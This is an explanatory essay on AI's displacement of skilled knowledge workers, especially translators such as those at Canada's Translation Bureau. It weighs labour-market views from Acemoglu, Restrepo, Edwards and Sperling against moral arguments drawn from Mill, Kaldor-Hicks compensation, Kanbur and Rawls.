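# AI and the displacement of skilled knowledge workers: a labour-market problem or a moral one?

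## What is being disputed, and what counts as displacement

Artificial intelligence now does much of the work that programmers, analysts, translators, paralegals and writers used to do by themselves. As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that take a goal and carry out the steps towards it with little supervision) write and test software, search and summarise records, draft reports and translate documents. Often a person only sets the task and checks the result. Some of the people who used to do this work lose jobs, commissions, pay or a way into the profession. Economists, philosophers, unions and governments dispute how many people lose out and what sort of problem this is. Some see a problem of jobs and wages, while others think the people who lose out are owed something. Others think that work gives people things money cannot replace, or that everything depends on who has the power to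 set terms.

Most of these descriptions have been applied to one event at the federal Translation Bureau in Ottawa, which translates and interprets for Canada's government departments. Under its business plan, the bureau will reduce its staff by 339 between 2025 and 2030 by not replacing employees who retire or resign. Morrison (2026) reported in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that the stated aim is to keep the bureau financially viable. The government has also built GCtranslate, an AI tool that public servants use to translate routine documents themselves. It trained the tool on the bureau's archive, which contains eight billion words according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), and translators check the quality of the output. By June 2026 public servants had used it to translate more than 300 million words.

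The Canadian government and its translators' union disagree about how much translators at the federal Translation Bureau have lost. The government's account suggests they have lost little. According to its *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), the professionals keep the complex work and the tool frees public servants for "higher-value work". The union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), sees a worse job and a worse service. In *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), it objected that the remaining translators would have to work faster with fewer resources, and that French speakers would suffer most because the bureau translates mainly from English into French. Nearly 70 academics, in an open letter that CAPE publicised, asked for a bilingualism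 centred on human skill and culture and not on productivity alone. The dispute was also about power by October 2026, when three public-service unions held a rare joint press conference on Parliament Hill with opposition members of parliament on the eve of collective bargaining, as Rebei (2026) reported in *Le français en paye le prix*.

Little of this concerns the translator herself. The union's vice-president, Antoine Hersberger, gave Capital Current, an Ottawa news outlet, the example of a taxpayer who misses a credit because a machine translated the explanation badly. That may be sound tactics, since a government probably worries more about French-speaking voters than about its own translators. But it leaves open what the translator has lost and whether anybody owes her for it, given that she and her colleagues wrote the texts on which the government trained the tool. Campa (2025), in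 *Human Right to Work and Humanlike AI at Work*, argues that people who lose their jobs to technical improvements they helped to achieve suffer an injustice. He has in mind the small, indirect contribution that every taxpayer makes by funding schools and research, and the translators' contribution was much larger and more direct.

### Three questions

Asking whether displacement is a labour-market problem or a moral one combines three separate questions: what kind of loss it is; who, if anyone, owes the displaced something, and what they owe; and which measures or arguments help them.

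Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can think that the worst part of losing a profession is losing the craft, yet believe that nobody did anything wrong and support ordinary retraining grants because nothing better is on offer. Someone else can think the loss is purely one of income and still insist that the firms that profit should compensate workers for it. Campa's position is also mixed. He says that technological unemployment is a legal and ethical issue as well as an economic one, citing Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to work and to protection against unemployment. Yet he grants that private employers have no moral duty to hire anyone in particular, so the duty he describes falls mostly on governments. He also admits that the Declaration does not bind a country until its legislators write the principle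 into law.

David Ricardo had believed that labour-saving machinery benefited every class, including workers, because goods would become cheaper and displaced workers would find other jobs. He retracted this view in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821). He now argued that a machine can maintain or increase its owner's profit while reducing the country's gross output, from which employers pay wages. He concluded that workers' fear of machinery was not just prejudice. He still advised against discouraging machines, because capital would then go abroad and leave workers even worse off.

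John Maynard Keynes gave the subject its usual name, technological unemployment, in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930). In the definition that Campa quotes, it is unemployment that arises because people discover ways of economising on labour faster than they "can find new uses for labour". Keynes thought this labour-market problem was temporary. He worried more about the longer run, in which he expected people to need only about fifteen hours of work a week and to have little idea how to spend the time this freed.

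According to Campa, most classical and neoclassical economists, though not Ricardo, have thought that technology changes the mix of jobs but leaves the overall unemployment rate about the same. They call the contrary belief the Luddite fallacy, after the English machine-breakers. Campa attributes a newer objection to engineers and futurists, who argue that the economists' view assumes machines are only tools and most workers can learn to operate them. AI agents make the first assumption harder to defend, since they do a fair amount of the operating themselves. It is also unclear where displaced workers would go. In earlier transitions, workers moved from farms to factories and from factories to services, where many took office and professional jobs, but office work is now changing too.

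### Knowledge work and exposure

A knowledge worker is someone paid mainly for handling information, judgement or expression, a term Peter Drucker popularised in the middle of the last century. Programmers, analysts and paralegals are knowledge workers, and translators clearly are too. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper, uses language professionals as its test case for what AI does to knowledge workers generally. The edges of the category are blurry, though. Sarah Michele, a German and Indonesian translator in Wales, also interpreted for charities that help victims of modern slavery, and her clients paid for her presence as well as her words. She told the Cambrian News, a Welsh newspaper, that she worries about what happens when nobody in the room can pick up a misunderstanding.

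Economists often use the task model, which describes a job as a bundle of tasks. A job's exposure is the share of those tasks that AI can do, or the share that researchers observe it doing. The two measures can give quite different figures. AI could do a lot of the work of Siân, a translator at a rural Welsh council who spoke to the same newspaper under an assumed name, but her council had only recently asked her team of seven to start using AI tools. Her exposure was high when measured by what AI can do, but still modest when measured by its use.

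Neither measure counts job losses, though people often treat them as if they did. In January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, said that AI would affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Business Today's *AI ‘tsunami’ will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026) explains that "affect" covers enhancement, elimination or transformation, so the 60% includes people who get a raise as well as people who are dismissed. In an interview that the World Economic Forum (2026) published the same month, Georgieva said that the fear of shrinking employment "so far is not proven by data", though she added that AI tends to eliminate entry-level functions.

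Business Today reported her as saying that AI had already enhanced about one job in ten in advanced economies. In the interview, one in ten is the share of jobs that require at least one new skill, and only about half of the new skills relate to information technology. These appear to be the same figure, in which case a statistic about new skills was turned into a claim about AI.

Work can even increase in an occupation that is highly exposed to AI. In Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023), the market analyst Arle Lommel pointed out that for many customers the alternative to a cheap machine translation is no translation at all. When the price drops, people order more, and some of the extra work needs a human to check it. The extra work doesn't necessarily leave translators better off, however. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) found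 that translator employment declined in American areas where more people took up Google Translate.

### Four forms of displacement

The economists Campa describes use "displacement" in a mild sense, holding that technology does not destroy jobs overall and that when a job vanishes in one place, another appears elsewhere. In arguments about AI, the word usually means a person's loss of a job, whether or not someone else gains one. Campa stresses this distinction between jobs and people. If total employment holds steady after a new technology arrives, the workers who lost their jobs may have found others, or younger workers may have filled the new posts while the older ones gave up looking and dropped out of the count.

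Campa is less careful about it when he looks for a compromise. He proposes an "ethical rate of unemployment", an idea from the economist James K. Galbraith, who calculated in 1998 that inequality declines when unemployment is below roughly 5.5% and rises when it is above. Campa would recalculate the figure with newer data. Even with newer data, an unemployment rate is a poor measure for knowledge workers, who can lose a great deal without becoming unemployed.

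Dismissal is the most familiar form of displacement. Campa's example is Dukaan, an Indian e-commerce start-up whose chief executive laid off 23 people, 90% of the support staff, after one of the firm's data scientists built a chatbot in two days. A dismissed worker has a date, a letter and in many countries a legal claim to notice or severance. The cause can still be unclear. Campa cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 4,600 American job cuts linked to AI between May 2023 and early 2024. The count included cuts made because technology had replaced tasks, but also cuts made to free up money for hiring people with AI experience. The second kind is not displacement by AI, because AI need not have taken over anyone's work.

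Displacement is much harder to see when it takes the form of hiring that never happens. Capital Current reported a union estimate that 339 workers at the Translation Bureau "will lose their jobs", but under the bureau's own plan no current employee does. The people who lose out are translation graduates who would have applied for those posts over five years, and nobody, including the graduates themselves, knows who they are. It is also uncertain whether AI is the cause. The union was already protesting against the plan in March 2025, some months before the ministry launched the first version of its translation tool, and the bureau's stated reason was money. A good translation tool probably makes it easier to leave a post empty, but nobody knows how many of the 339 posts would have been cut without it.

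This form of displacement matters most at the start of careers. Fortune (2026) cited an analysis by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which estimated that junior jobs, such as graphic designer or marketing analyst, face two to three times the automation risk of their managers' jobs, or more. Existing protections also tend not to cover this form. Italy's constitution promises workers support in involuntary unemployment, but Campa notes that for seventy years only people who had lost a secure job received it. Young Italians who had never started working were excluded because, legally, they had not lost a job.

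Freelancers lose commissions, and there may be no announcement. Harlequin France was unusual in announcing, around the beginning of 2026, that it would end its freelance translators' contracts and use AI. More often, clients just email less. When the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members about two years earlier, more than a third of the translators said they had already lost work to AI. These are self-reports, and freelancers seldom know why a client stopped getting in touch. Sarah Michele's last translation job had been three months before she spoke to the Cambrian News, and at 46 she was looking to retrain. A decade earlier she had taken a job with Google improving its language models, where she said she was in effect working for "the people who would put me out of a job".

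Finally, a person can keep a job but lose much of the pay or skilled work that made it worth having. Most of the work Sarah Michele still gets is proofreading AI translations. It pays significantly less than translating, although she sometimes has to rewrite the whole text, which takes longer than starting from scratch. Iestyn Tyne, a writer and translator from Gwynedd, heard from former colleagues that their council had made them proofreaders of AI output, a change he called "soul-destroying". A count of jobs at that council would not show this change. *Behind the Screen*, a study from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, suggests that the effects of machine translation on language professionals are most obvious in their tasks and the quality of their jobs, not in lost employment.

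A change of tasks is not always a demotion. If the Canadian government is right, the bureau's translators will spend less time on routine memos and more on texts that need them, and some may welcome this. Siân runs her own Welsh through Google Translate, keeps whichever version reads better, and says she is not worried about her job. Similar software has cut Sarah Michele's income. But Siân has a council post and decides which sentence to keep, while Sarah Michele takes a lower rate to repair a text that she would sometimes rather have written herself.

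## The view that it is a labour-market problem

Most economists would explain the difference between Siân and Sarah Michele by which parts of their work the software took over. It took over only some of Siân's drafting, but it took over the translating that clients used to pay Sarah Michele for. In the economists' account, a new technology takes over tasks and seldom a whole job. It makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it, and in time it creates new kinds of work. On this view, the harm falls mainly on people who have to change jobs, and governments can treat it much as they treat other job losses.

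James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this case in *The End of Work?* (2026). Even if AI can draft a good legal brief, he argues, law firms are still some way from reorganising to do without most of their lawyers, who also earn clients' trust and take responsibility for decisions. A programmer can start using AI almost at once, but a large company has to get the tools through security and legal review, find the budget and train thousands of employees before it can manage with fewer engineers. Even then, demand for the work may grow. More people make film special effects today than before computer-generated imagery.

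The claim about new work has long historical support. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Autor (2024) points out that many of the best-paid jobs, including software engineer and patent lawyer, exist only because of some innovation. Some of the professions that AI now threatens are therefore fairly recent products of technology. This supports the economists' case, though it may not reassure people who work in those professions.

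Whether cheaper output saves jobs depends on how much more of it people want. If AI doubles the number of words a translator can finish in an hour, customers have to order twice as many words to keep her hours the same. That is plausible for the customers Arle Lommel described, who would otherwise have bought no translation at all, but much less plausible for the White House. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what a staff of about thirty-five did when he ran the Council of Economic Advisers. To keep all thirty-five busy, the president would have to want three and a half times as much economic advice, despite having limited time to read it. Furman also worries about the people who learn by doing this work, and he thinks whether AI should replace them matters more than whether it could.

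Mechanisation first helped and then hurt weavers in the British cotton industry. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, and the extra yarn raised the demand for weavers. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. British wages eventually rose, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, because railways, newer manufacturing industries and clerical work created better jobs.

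### The task model in numbers

The task model makes these claims precise. In its simplest form, a country's output requires a fixed list of tasks, and buyers spend the same amount on each one. If people do 60% of the tasks and machines do the rest, workers therefore receive 60% of the income. The average wage is then:

average wage = (share of tasks done by labour) × (output per worker)

Suppose output per worker is 100 and labour's share of tasks is 0.60, so the wage is 60. AI takes over three tasks in every hundred, and labour's share falls to 0.57. Because AI does those tasks more cheaply, output per worker rises by 3%, to 103. The new wage is 0.57 × 103 = 58.71, a fall of 2.15%. Workers are worse off although the country is richer. To keep the wage at 60, output per worker would have to rise by about 5.3%, to 60 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 105.3.

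The machine owners' income per worker rises from 40 to 44.29, a gain of 4.29, while workers lose 1.29. The owners could compensate the workers in full and still be better off, so the change passes the compensation test whether or not they pay anything.

A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one that takes over the same tasks. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoğlu and Johnson, 2023) calls the mediocre kind "so-so automation" and contrasts it with early car manufacturing, where productivity rose so much that automation stimulated new jobs. By this standard, a customer-service chatbot that is only slightly cheaper than the staff it replaces is about the worst case.

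New tasks push wages back up. If AI also creates enough new work for people to win back half of the lost share, labour does 58.5% of tasks and the wage is 60.26, slightly higher than at the start. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether that new work will appear, and for whom. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016. By the equation above, output per worker had to rise by about 11.5% over those 35 years to keep average pay level, and it rose far more. So average pay could grow while labour's share shrank. But workers without a college degree had weak wage growth, and in some decades their real wages fell. Much of the new work after 1980 was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, for which displaced factory and clerical workers were often not qualified.

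The equation gives one wage for everybody and assumes that everybody has a job, so it leaves out dismissed translators and graduates whom nobody hires. It also treats all tasks alike, but Acemoglu and colleagues think it matters a great deal which ones a machine takes. Expertise earns money only if somebody needs it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year, while school crossing guards, who do a similar job on the ground, earn around $40,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it threatened to make storytelling itself cheap.

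Acemoglu and colleagues give translation as an example of expertise losing its value. They expect the most expert translators to stay in demand for work such as diplomacy and books, in fewer but better-paid jobs. The Canadian government's account of its own translators is similar, but the freelancers whom Harlequin France dropped were book translators.

### Where the economists part on policy

People who share this picture still disagree about what to do, and Pethokoukis would do the least. "Jobs are not the goal of an economy", he wrote in *Brace yourself* (2025), partly in response to the news that Salesforce, a software company, had cut 4,000 customer-support jobs after deploying AI agents. He took such stories as a sign that the technology was real, since a powerful invention should change the staff firms want. If AI makes people much richer, he expects some to choose to work less, because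 the lowest pay they would accept will rise. He also thinks new work needs no government planner. According to the MIT Stone Center's *New Work in the Age of AI Doesn't Need a Government Planner* (2026), his post of the same title drew on research by Autor and co-authors.

Yet Pethokoukis concedes that work is a source of identity and meaning, and that a society would be politically unstable if millions of its people suddenly became economically unnecessary. Both points suggest that jobs are more than a means to output.

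Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labour economist, also rejects the idea that AI will create a permanent "idle class", but she wants a much better safety net. In *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, an interview with the technology newsletter Platformer, she accepted that a firm might one day need 20 people where it used to need 200. She said the other 180 would look for work and the vast majority would find it, because the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. She compared this to the pandemic, when half of the workers in leisure and hospitality lost their jobs within three weeks. The labour market recovered in three years, with the help of benefits, stimulus cheques and protection from eviction.

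Perhaps Edwards's most useful argument is that governments don't need to know how many jobs AI has destroyed. Firms may not know exactly why they cut staff, and a person without an income needs help whatever the cause. American unemployment insurance covers only formal employees, generally stops after 26 weeks and in effect requires permission from the former employer, who pays higher taxes for granting it. She would replace it with a short, generous benefit that almost anyone could claim, followed by a longer one that includes counselling and requires a new application. A separate programme would help those who still had no job to change what they can offer employers. The short benefit could reach people whom existing schemes tend to miss, such as freelancers and perhaps even graduates who have never had a job.

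Edwards says less about the quality of the jobs that people find. She says that people who graduated into the 2008 recession got jobs, and that "it wasn't what they wanted, but they're still working". A former translator who now works in a shop would also count as still working. Solon and Gramm make the opposite complaint in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Whether they are right depends on how particular programmes have performed, and the record is mixed.

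Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, thinks the goal should be full employment. He opposes universal basic income and newer proposals such as an "AI dividend" that a public fund would pay to every American. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues that these plans undervalue the purpose and social connection people get from work, and that they would probably use up the money needed to create jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also quotes his labour-market argument that when employers compete for staff, workers get several offers and can demand better pay and conditions. An equal payment to everyone may let some people wait longer for a good offer, but it doesn't create those offers.

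Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* describes "double dignity jobs", decent jobs in which people help others to live with dignity, such as carer, school counsellor or adviser to people leaving prison. Eight million American pupils attend schools without a counsellor. His compact would also guarantee a floor of wages, health care, paid leave and savings, and give extra help to workers and places that lose out even when the country as a whole gains.

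Sperling calculates that a universal basic income would cost more than $3 trillion a year. For roughly $1 trillion less, he says, the country could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, a total of $1.5 trillion, and also pay for child allowances, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training. For knowledge workers, however, these would mostly be different jobs at lower pay. The median American data scientist earned $113,000 in 2024, so one who became a school counsellor under Sperling's plan would probably take a large pay cut and give up her field, though she might like the work better.

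Acemoglu and colleagues want to change what firms build, so that fewer people need a benefit or a public job. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Many useful technologies fail this test. A faster tool or a better version of an existing machine may raise or lower wages, depending on how far prices fall. Automation takes tasks away from people. "Expertise-levelling" technology lets less trained people do what specialists used to do. The pulse oximeter, for example, lets a medical technician measure a patient's blood oxygen without a laboratory test, which is good for technicians but may not be for laboratory staff. Only technology that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker, as when fibre-optic cables and smart lighting gave electricians new systems to master.

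Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too little AI that supports workers. Managers sometimes automate to weaken a union, or to keep profits that scarce workers would otherwise share, even if productivity suffers. AI developers build what those managers want to buy, and many are also pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine directions for policy. Governments could use their spending on health care and education to favour AI that supports staff, hire more AI experts of their own, fund research on how people and AI can work together, and run prize competitions for developers. They could tax hiring and software more equally, enforce antitrust law more strictly, give workers a say in how AI is developed, and strengthen people's legal claim to the expertise on which firms train AI. They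 could also loosen occupational licensing, so that nurse practitioners with good tools could do more of what doctors do.

The last of these would make life harder for some of the professionals most worried about AI, since it would level expertise by law. The proposal on training would help them more directly. Acemoglu and colleagues describe firms that use their employees' work to build a system that can replace those employees. The Canadian translators are close to that case, because the government used their archive to train GCtranslate.

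The paper annoyed the economist Joshua Gans, although he shares its wish for technology that leaves people better off and more equal. In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, he complains that he still does not know what the term means. He has a point, since the same tool can be pro-worker or not depending on its use. The American patent office has a search tool that finds documents similar to one an examiner has already picked out. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker, assuming examiners will spend the time they save on deeper comparisons. If examiners process applications faster instead, it may only save labour. An official would have to guess which will happen before deciding whether to subsidise the tool. AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* similarly argues that planners lack the knowledge to steer technology. People expected cash machines to replace bank tellers,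 for instance, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service.

### If growth no longer depends on workers

These remedies all work best if there is still demand for human labour somewhere in the economy, and the main economic objection is that there may not be. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who developed much of the modern task model with Acemoglu and sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, examines this possibility in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that the world's computing power will keep growing without limit.

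Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. Other work, such as crafts, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. He proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. No bottleneck stays exclusively human, even though Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, that trading partners should specialise in what they do relatively best, might suggest otherwise. If one did, the fixed amount of human work would hold back growth in everything else, and it would be worth putting computers on that work too.

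From that point a person is valuable because she saves computing power. If a computer would need 50 units of computing to do her task, she frees 50 units for something else. Leaving supplementary work aside, Restrepo's result is:

output = A × (computing power + the computing equivalent of human labour)

Here A is the output that one extra unit of computing produces. A worker's wage settles at A times the computing needed to replace her in whichever of her tasks takes the most computing to replicate. The wage stays above zero because computing is never free, but it stops rising with the economy. Suppose the whole workforce is equivalent to 100 units of computing and A is 1. When the economy has 100 units of computing, output is 200 and the labour share is 50%. When it has 900 units, output is 1,000 and the labour share is 10%. At 9,900 units the share is 1%, and total wages are still 100.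 Supplementary work does not raise wages above this limit, because firms leave it to people only while people cost less than computers.

Restrepo also finds, more reassuringly, that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce everything in the old way and earn the old wages. A competitive economy already produces efficiently, so this move cannot increase total output. The workers must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone.

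The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, and data centres have driven up their price, its inhabitants may no longer be able to live in the old way. Restrepo replies that AI should help to expand the supply of such resources, and that the total of wages and income from land would rise in any case. That is less help to people who own no land. The result also applies to workers as a group, so individual workers can still lose.

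The harm is only partly a matter of transition. If computing power limits automation, the transition is gradual and total wages rise throughout, as people move out of each task that computers take over. If progress in algorithms limits it, some workers lose income suddenly, and a skill's wage drops when AI masters the last task that only people with that skill could do. Either way, wages do not catch up with growth afterwards. Keeping workers' share of national income from collapsing would require permanent redistribution, and Restrepo mentions a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

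Restrepo's model weakens the case for some of the remedies. Everyone in it can have a job, so the labour share could be close to zero even with Sperling's full employment. If workers asked for more than the price of the computing that could replace them, employers would buy the computing. New tasks, which Acemoglu and colleagues hope will restore the labour share, would not do so because AI could do them as well.

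The model describes a long-run limit and gives no date for reaching it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By those estimates, human brains together still have thousands of times more computing capacity than computers do. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to translate a memo, in which case translators would reach the limit long before most people. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant and that it would be foolish to plan as if it were certain. They also wrote in February 2026 that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. That claim is harder to defend after Furman's estimate for the White House economists nine months later.

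Pethokoukis (2025), in *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK*, calls Restrepo's paper "basically a good news story" because it describes a far richer society. He also expects people to pay extra for human work as they get richer, as they already do for live music and personal trainers. Restrepo answers that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked that touch. This is persuasive for medicine but much less so for concerts. If customers would refuse to accept some work from a machine at any price, Restrepo's cap on wages does not apply to that work.

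### What the view takes for granted

Acemoglu and colleagues write that automation "is not immoral or intrinsically undesirable", and say in an endnote that they are discussing the market value of work, not its intrinsic, spiritual or ethical value. That is a reasonable limit for an economics paper, but anyone who concludes from it that a worker who has found another job at the same pay has lost nothing is taking a moral position.

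The labour-market view also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Ride-hailing apps made it much easier to become a driver, and the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average. Acemoglu and colleagues, who do not count the apps as pro-worker, observe that the change was bad for existing drivers and good for the newcomers, who now vastly outnumber them. Whether the greater number of newcomers justifies the existing drivers' losses is an ethical question. Calling such a change a "transition" involves a similar judgement about gains that come later, since many handloom weavers died before British wages recovered.

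In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that 40% unemployment and a three-day working week are the same thing. The total amount of work is the same, since five people who each work three days do fifteen days' work, and so do three people who work five days while two have no job. But in the first case everybody has a four-day weekend, while in the second, two people have all the extra free time and no wages, unless somebody shares income with them. Tabarrok is right that less work could be good news, but that depends on who gets the time and who gets the money.

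Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to stating a moral premise when they call for laws against "expertise theft". Theft is a wrong as well as a financial loss, but the wage equation measures only the effect on pay. The average wage would fall from 60 to 58.71 whether a system was trained on translators' own archive without their consent or an equally good one was written from scratch.

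## The view that it is a question of what displaced workers are owed

A displaced translator can be much worse off without anybody owing her anything. John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument for this in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may interfere with people's conduct only to prevent harm to others, but that not every harm justifies interference. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's losses. Society still gives "the disappointed competitors" no legal or moral right to be spared, because mankind does better when people aren't deterred from pursuing their aims by such losses. Mill made exceptions only for winners who use fraud, treachery or force.

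Most people probably accept this when the competitor is human. If Sarah Michele had lost her clients to a faster translator in Cardiff, nobody would expect that translator to compensate her. It isn't obvious why a software company that offers the same clients a cheaper service should owe her more. Her clients also never promised to keep buying from her.

Replacement by a machine differs from Mill's examples in some ways. A candidate who fails one examination can sit another, but a translator whose whole field has switched to software has no similar job to apply for. An employer also doesn't compete with its own staff. Dukaan's chief executive controlled the jobs of the 23 support workers and gained by ending them. These differences make the loss bigger and its cause clearer, but they don't refute Mill, whose reason was that people in general do better under this freedom. That reason is weakest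 for a chatbot that is barely cheaper than the staff it replaces, because hardly anyone gains. Mill also remarked that such conflicts of interest often arise from "bad social institutions". If better unemployment insurance would remove some of the suffering, a country can't call all of it unavoidable.

Someone can have no right to be spared a loss and still have a right to help afterwards. Mill seems to have believed both. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he imagined a landowner who pays his labourers 2,000 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) and harvests 2,400, which leaves him 400. He then has half of them spend a year on a permanent improvement, after which the land needs only half as many workers. If it then yields only 1,500 quarters, he pays out 1,000 and keeps 500. He gains 100 quarters a year, while his labourers lose 1,000.

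Mill doubted that this happened often, since owners usually introduced improvements slowly and paid for them out of growing savings. He also thought that machinery benefited labourers in the end. But he insisted that governments must relieve, and if possible prevent, the harm to the generation that lives through the change. He thought legislators should slow the spread of machinery if it was fast enough to cut seriously into the funds that pay for labour. Printing put copyists out of work, and compositors and pressmen soon outnumbered them, but Mill did not suggest that these were the same people. He described workers in the copyists' position as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity", though nobody had wronged them.

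On this view, a translator's clients are free to use the software and her government owes her help, though Mill did not say how much.

### Gains that could pay for losses

Suppose translation software is worth 100 to the firms that sell it and the customers who use it, and costs translators 40, for which nobody compensates them. Under the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, the change is still an improvement, because the winners could give the translators 40 and remain 60 ahead. The change Mill's landowner makes would fail the test unless his dismissed labourers soon found other work, because an extra 100 quarters cannot make up for a loss of 1,000.

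Economists wanted a compensation test because they had no agreed way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. Economists could avoid such comparisons by approving only changes that hurt nobody, but almost every real change hurts someone. The compensation test lets them conclude that there is more to share without deciding who should get it. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes him as saying that whether the landlords should receive anything was "a political question", on which he could hardly give an opinion as an economist.

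A defender of the test can add that people who lose from one displacement gain from others. The translator, for example, wears cheap clothes because power looms replaced hand-loom weavers. Over a lifetime she may gain more from other people's displacement than she loses from her own, though this is not guaranteed.

Hicks knew that the losers usually got nothing. He wrote that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation that would make it roughly harmless. Yet he denied that losers should always be compensated, and in a footnote he was toughest on the victims of inventions. In their case, he thought the argument that people ought to have allowed for the risk was "probably a decisive consideration", since an economy depends on people looking ahead.

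Hicks's footnote is hard to apply to today's professionals. Arnet (2023) argues in *"Technological Unemployment" and the Writers' Strike* that losing a job to technology is bad luck unless we expect workers to predict every major technological change. Even specialists found that difficult. In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, a philosophy paper, Parr (2022) followed leading labour economists in expecting low- and medium-skilled workers to be hit hardest. If that was the expert view in 2022, it is unreasonable to blame somebody who chose a translation degree in 2015. The footnote has more force against a student who chooses a translation degree now.

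In *Pareto's Revenge*, the economist Ravi Kanbur (2005) makes the main objection to the test. If the winners do pay, nobody is worse off and the test adds nothing. If they don't, Kanbur sees no reason to count the change as an improvement, unless one adds up gains and losses and gives everybody's money the same weight. That is a moral judgement, and others are possible. One common method, which holds for changes that are small compared with people's incomes, divides each gain or loss by the income of the person who receives or bears it. If the winners are four times as rich as the translators, their gain of 100 counts as 25, which is less than the translators' loss of 40. Under this method, the software counts as an improvement only if the winners are less than two and a half times as rich as the translators.

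Kanbur became unhappy with weights as well, because they still let one poor person's gain cancel another's loss. He imagines a reform that gives one poor person 100 and takes 30 from another who is equally poor. A redesigned version costs 10 to arrange and gives each of them 30. He prefers the second version, although it adds 60 in total rather than 70, because nobody becomes poorer. The gains from the translation software could be shared in the same way. If a levy cost 10 to run and paid the translators their full 40, the winners would still have 50.

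The test can also give contradictory results. According to Feldman, Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that this can happen when a change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another. The winners may be able to compensate the losers for the change, and once it has happened, the losers may be able to compensate the winners for reversing it. The test then counts both the change and its reversal as improvements. This problem doesn't appear in the example with 100 and 40 because everything there is measured in money.

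Kanbur suggests a general system of transfers that keeps everyone above a social minimum. With that in place, governments could mostly judge each change by its total gain. But a laid-off analyst will often stay above any such minimum. Kanbur supports specific compensation for losers like her mainly because they might otherwise block reform, a reason that applies only to people with the power to do so.

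### From Rawls to Nozick

Howard Nye, a philosopher at the University of Alberta, thinks the duty to help displaced workers does not depend on anyone's politics. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that both John Rawls, the leading philosopher of the egalitarian left, and Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian, are committed to it. His argument from Rawls is the simpler one:

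1. Social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.
2. Automation has harmed some of the least advantaged by pushing them into worse jobs or out of work.
3. Governments could raise these workers' living standards without doing more harm than good.
4. Governments therefore have a duty to do so.

Nye assumes the third premise and does not compare the measures he lists, which include a basic income, higher minimum wages, more spending on education and more worker control of firms. The second premise is harder to defend for knowledge workers. He supports it with evidence about blue-collar workers, such as a study in which 41% of displaced manufacturing workers were still unemployed or had left the labour force three years later. He expected white-collar workers to follow, but few programmers or lawyers are among the least advantaged, even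 after losing a job. Rawls's principle might even favour replacing some of them, if that gave poor people legal advice they could not afford before.

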